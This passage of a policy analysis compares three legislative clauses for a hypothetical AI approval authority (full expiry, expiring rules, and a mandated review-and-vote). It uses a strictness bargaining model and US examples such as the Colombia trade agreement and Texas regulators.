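A legislature can ignore even a good review unless it has to vote on the findings. Since 1974 Congress has at times promised to vote on trade agreements within a fixed period and without amendments. Such a promise depends on each chamber keeping to its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not vote on the agreement until 2011.

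A ban on unrelated amendments would help less than it seems. Patrick gained his leverage over the Texas Medical Board by holding back its renewal, not by amending it. A guaranteed vote would have prevented this delay. But it would not have saved Section 702, because the House voted on an extension and rejected it. It also can't stop a president from refusing to sign a renewal until Congress passes something else.

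If the law banned all amendments, legislators could only accept or reject the bill, so its drafter would gain the power of the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Allowing amendments on the same subject would let legislators fix a bad draft, but industry could also ask for related changes, like the higher burden of proof in the Senate's chemicals bill.

### Three clauses for one authority

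Suppose that Congress is choosing between three clauses for an AI approval authority:

- **Full expiry.** The authority and the ban on unapproved models end after five years unless Congress renews them.
- **Expiring rules.** The authority and the ban are permanent, but each testing rule ends after two years unless the authority reissues it.
- **Review and vote.** The authority and the ban are permanent. Every five years independent reviewers publish a report, and both chambers must vote on a bill based on it. A simple majority is enough, and if the bill fails, the existing law continues.

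The earlier bargaining example shows how each would work. Strictness runs from 0 to 10. A majority in Congress wants 6 and writes the bill, and a blocker wants 2. In the last column, Congress cannot pass any bill, perhaps because the two chambers are fighting over something else.

| Clause | Captured authority, now at 2 | Sound authority, now at 6 | Sound authority, deadlocked Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
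| Full expiry | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expiring rules | 2 or less | 6 | 6 |
| Review and vote | 6 if the blocker is a Senate minority, 2 if it is the president | 6 | 6 |

Expiring rules fail when the authority is captured, because its managers can reissue the weak rules and let the strict ones lapse, which is easier than repealing the strict ones. In this case, it works better to set an expiry date for the whole authority, unless negotiations over renewal break down, as they did over Texas's home-building regulator.

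The result of a review and vote depends on how the opponent blocks changes to the law. If a Senate minority has been preventing a vote, guaranteeing one lets the majority pass the law it wants. If the president is protecting the captured authority, a veto keeps the law at 2 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it.

Full expiry fails when the authority is sound, because the majority has to weaken the authority to get it renewed. If only the rules expire, the authority keeps its powers and its tests stay current, but its staff would be rewriting rules almost all the time. To replace a rule adopted in January 2028, they would have to publish a draft by about January 2029 to leave a year for comments and changes before the rule expires.

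A review and vote also leaves a sound authority at 6 as long as the majority wants it there. But if a later majority wants 2, the guaranteed vote works against the authority, because a Senate minority can no longer hold up a bill to weaken it, as it could under the ordinary rules. Only a veto would then save the present law. Congress could require 60 Senate votes to weaken the authority and a simple majority to strengthen it, but many bills would do some of each, and someone would have to decide which threshold applied.

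In a deadlock, full expiry produces the worst result, a lapse that most members do not want. If the ban outlasted the authority, the result would be 10 instead of 0. Expiring rules work best, because the authority can update its tests without Congress. After a review and vote, the authority would survive, but the faults in its statute would remain even if the reviewers had described them clearly.

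Congress could make the authority's rules expire and also require a periodic review and vote on its statute. The independent reviewers could examine each rule before it expired and publish their advice, so that a captured authority could not drop a strict rule unnoticed. If the authority dropped the rule anyway and the president supported that decision, Congress would still need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to restore it.
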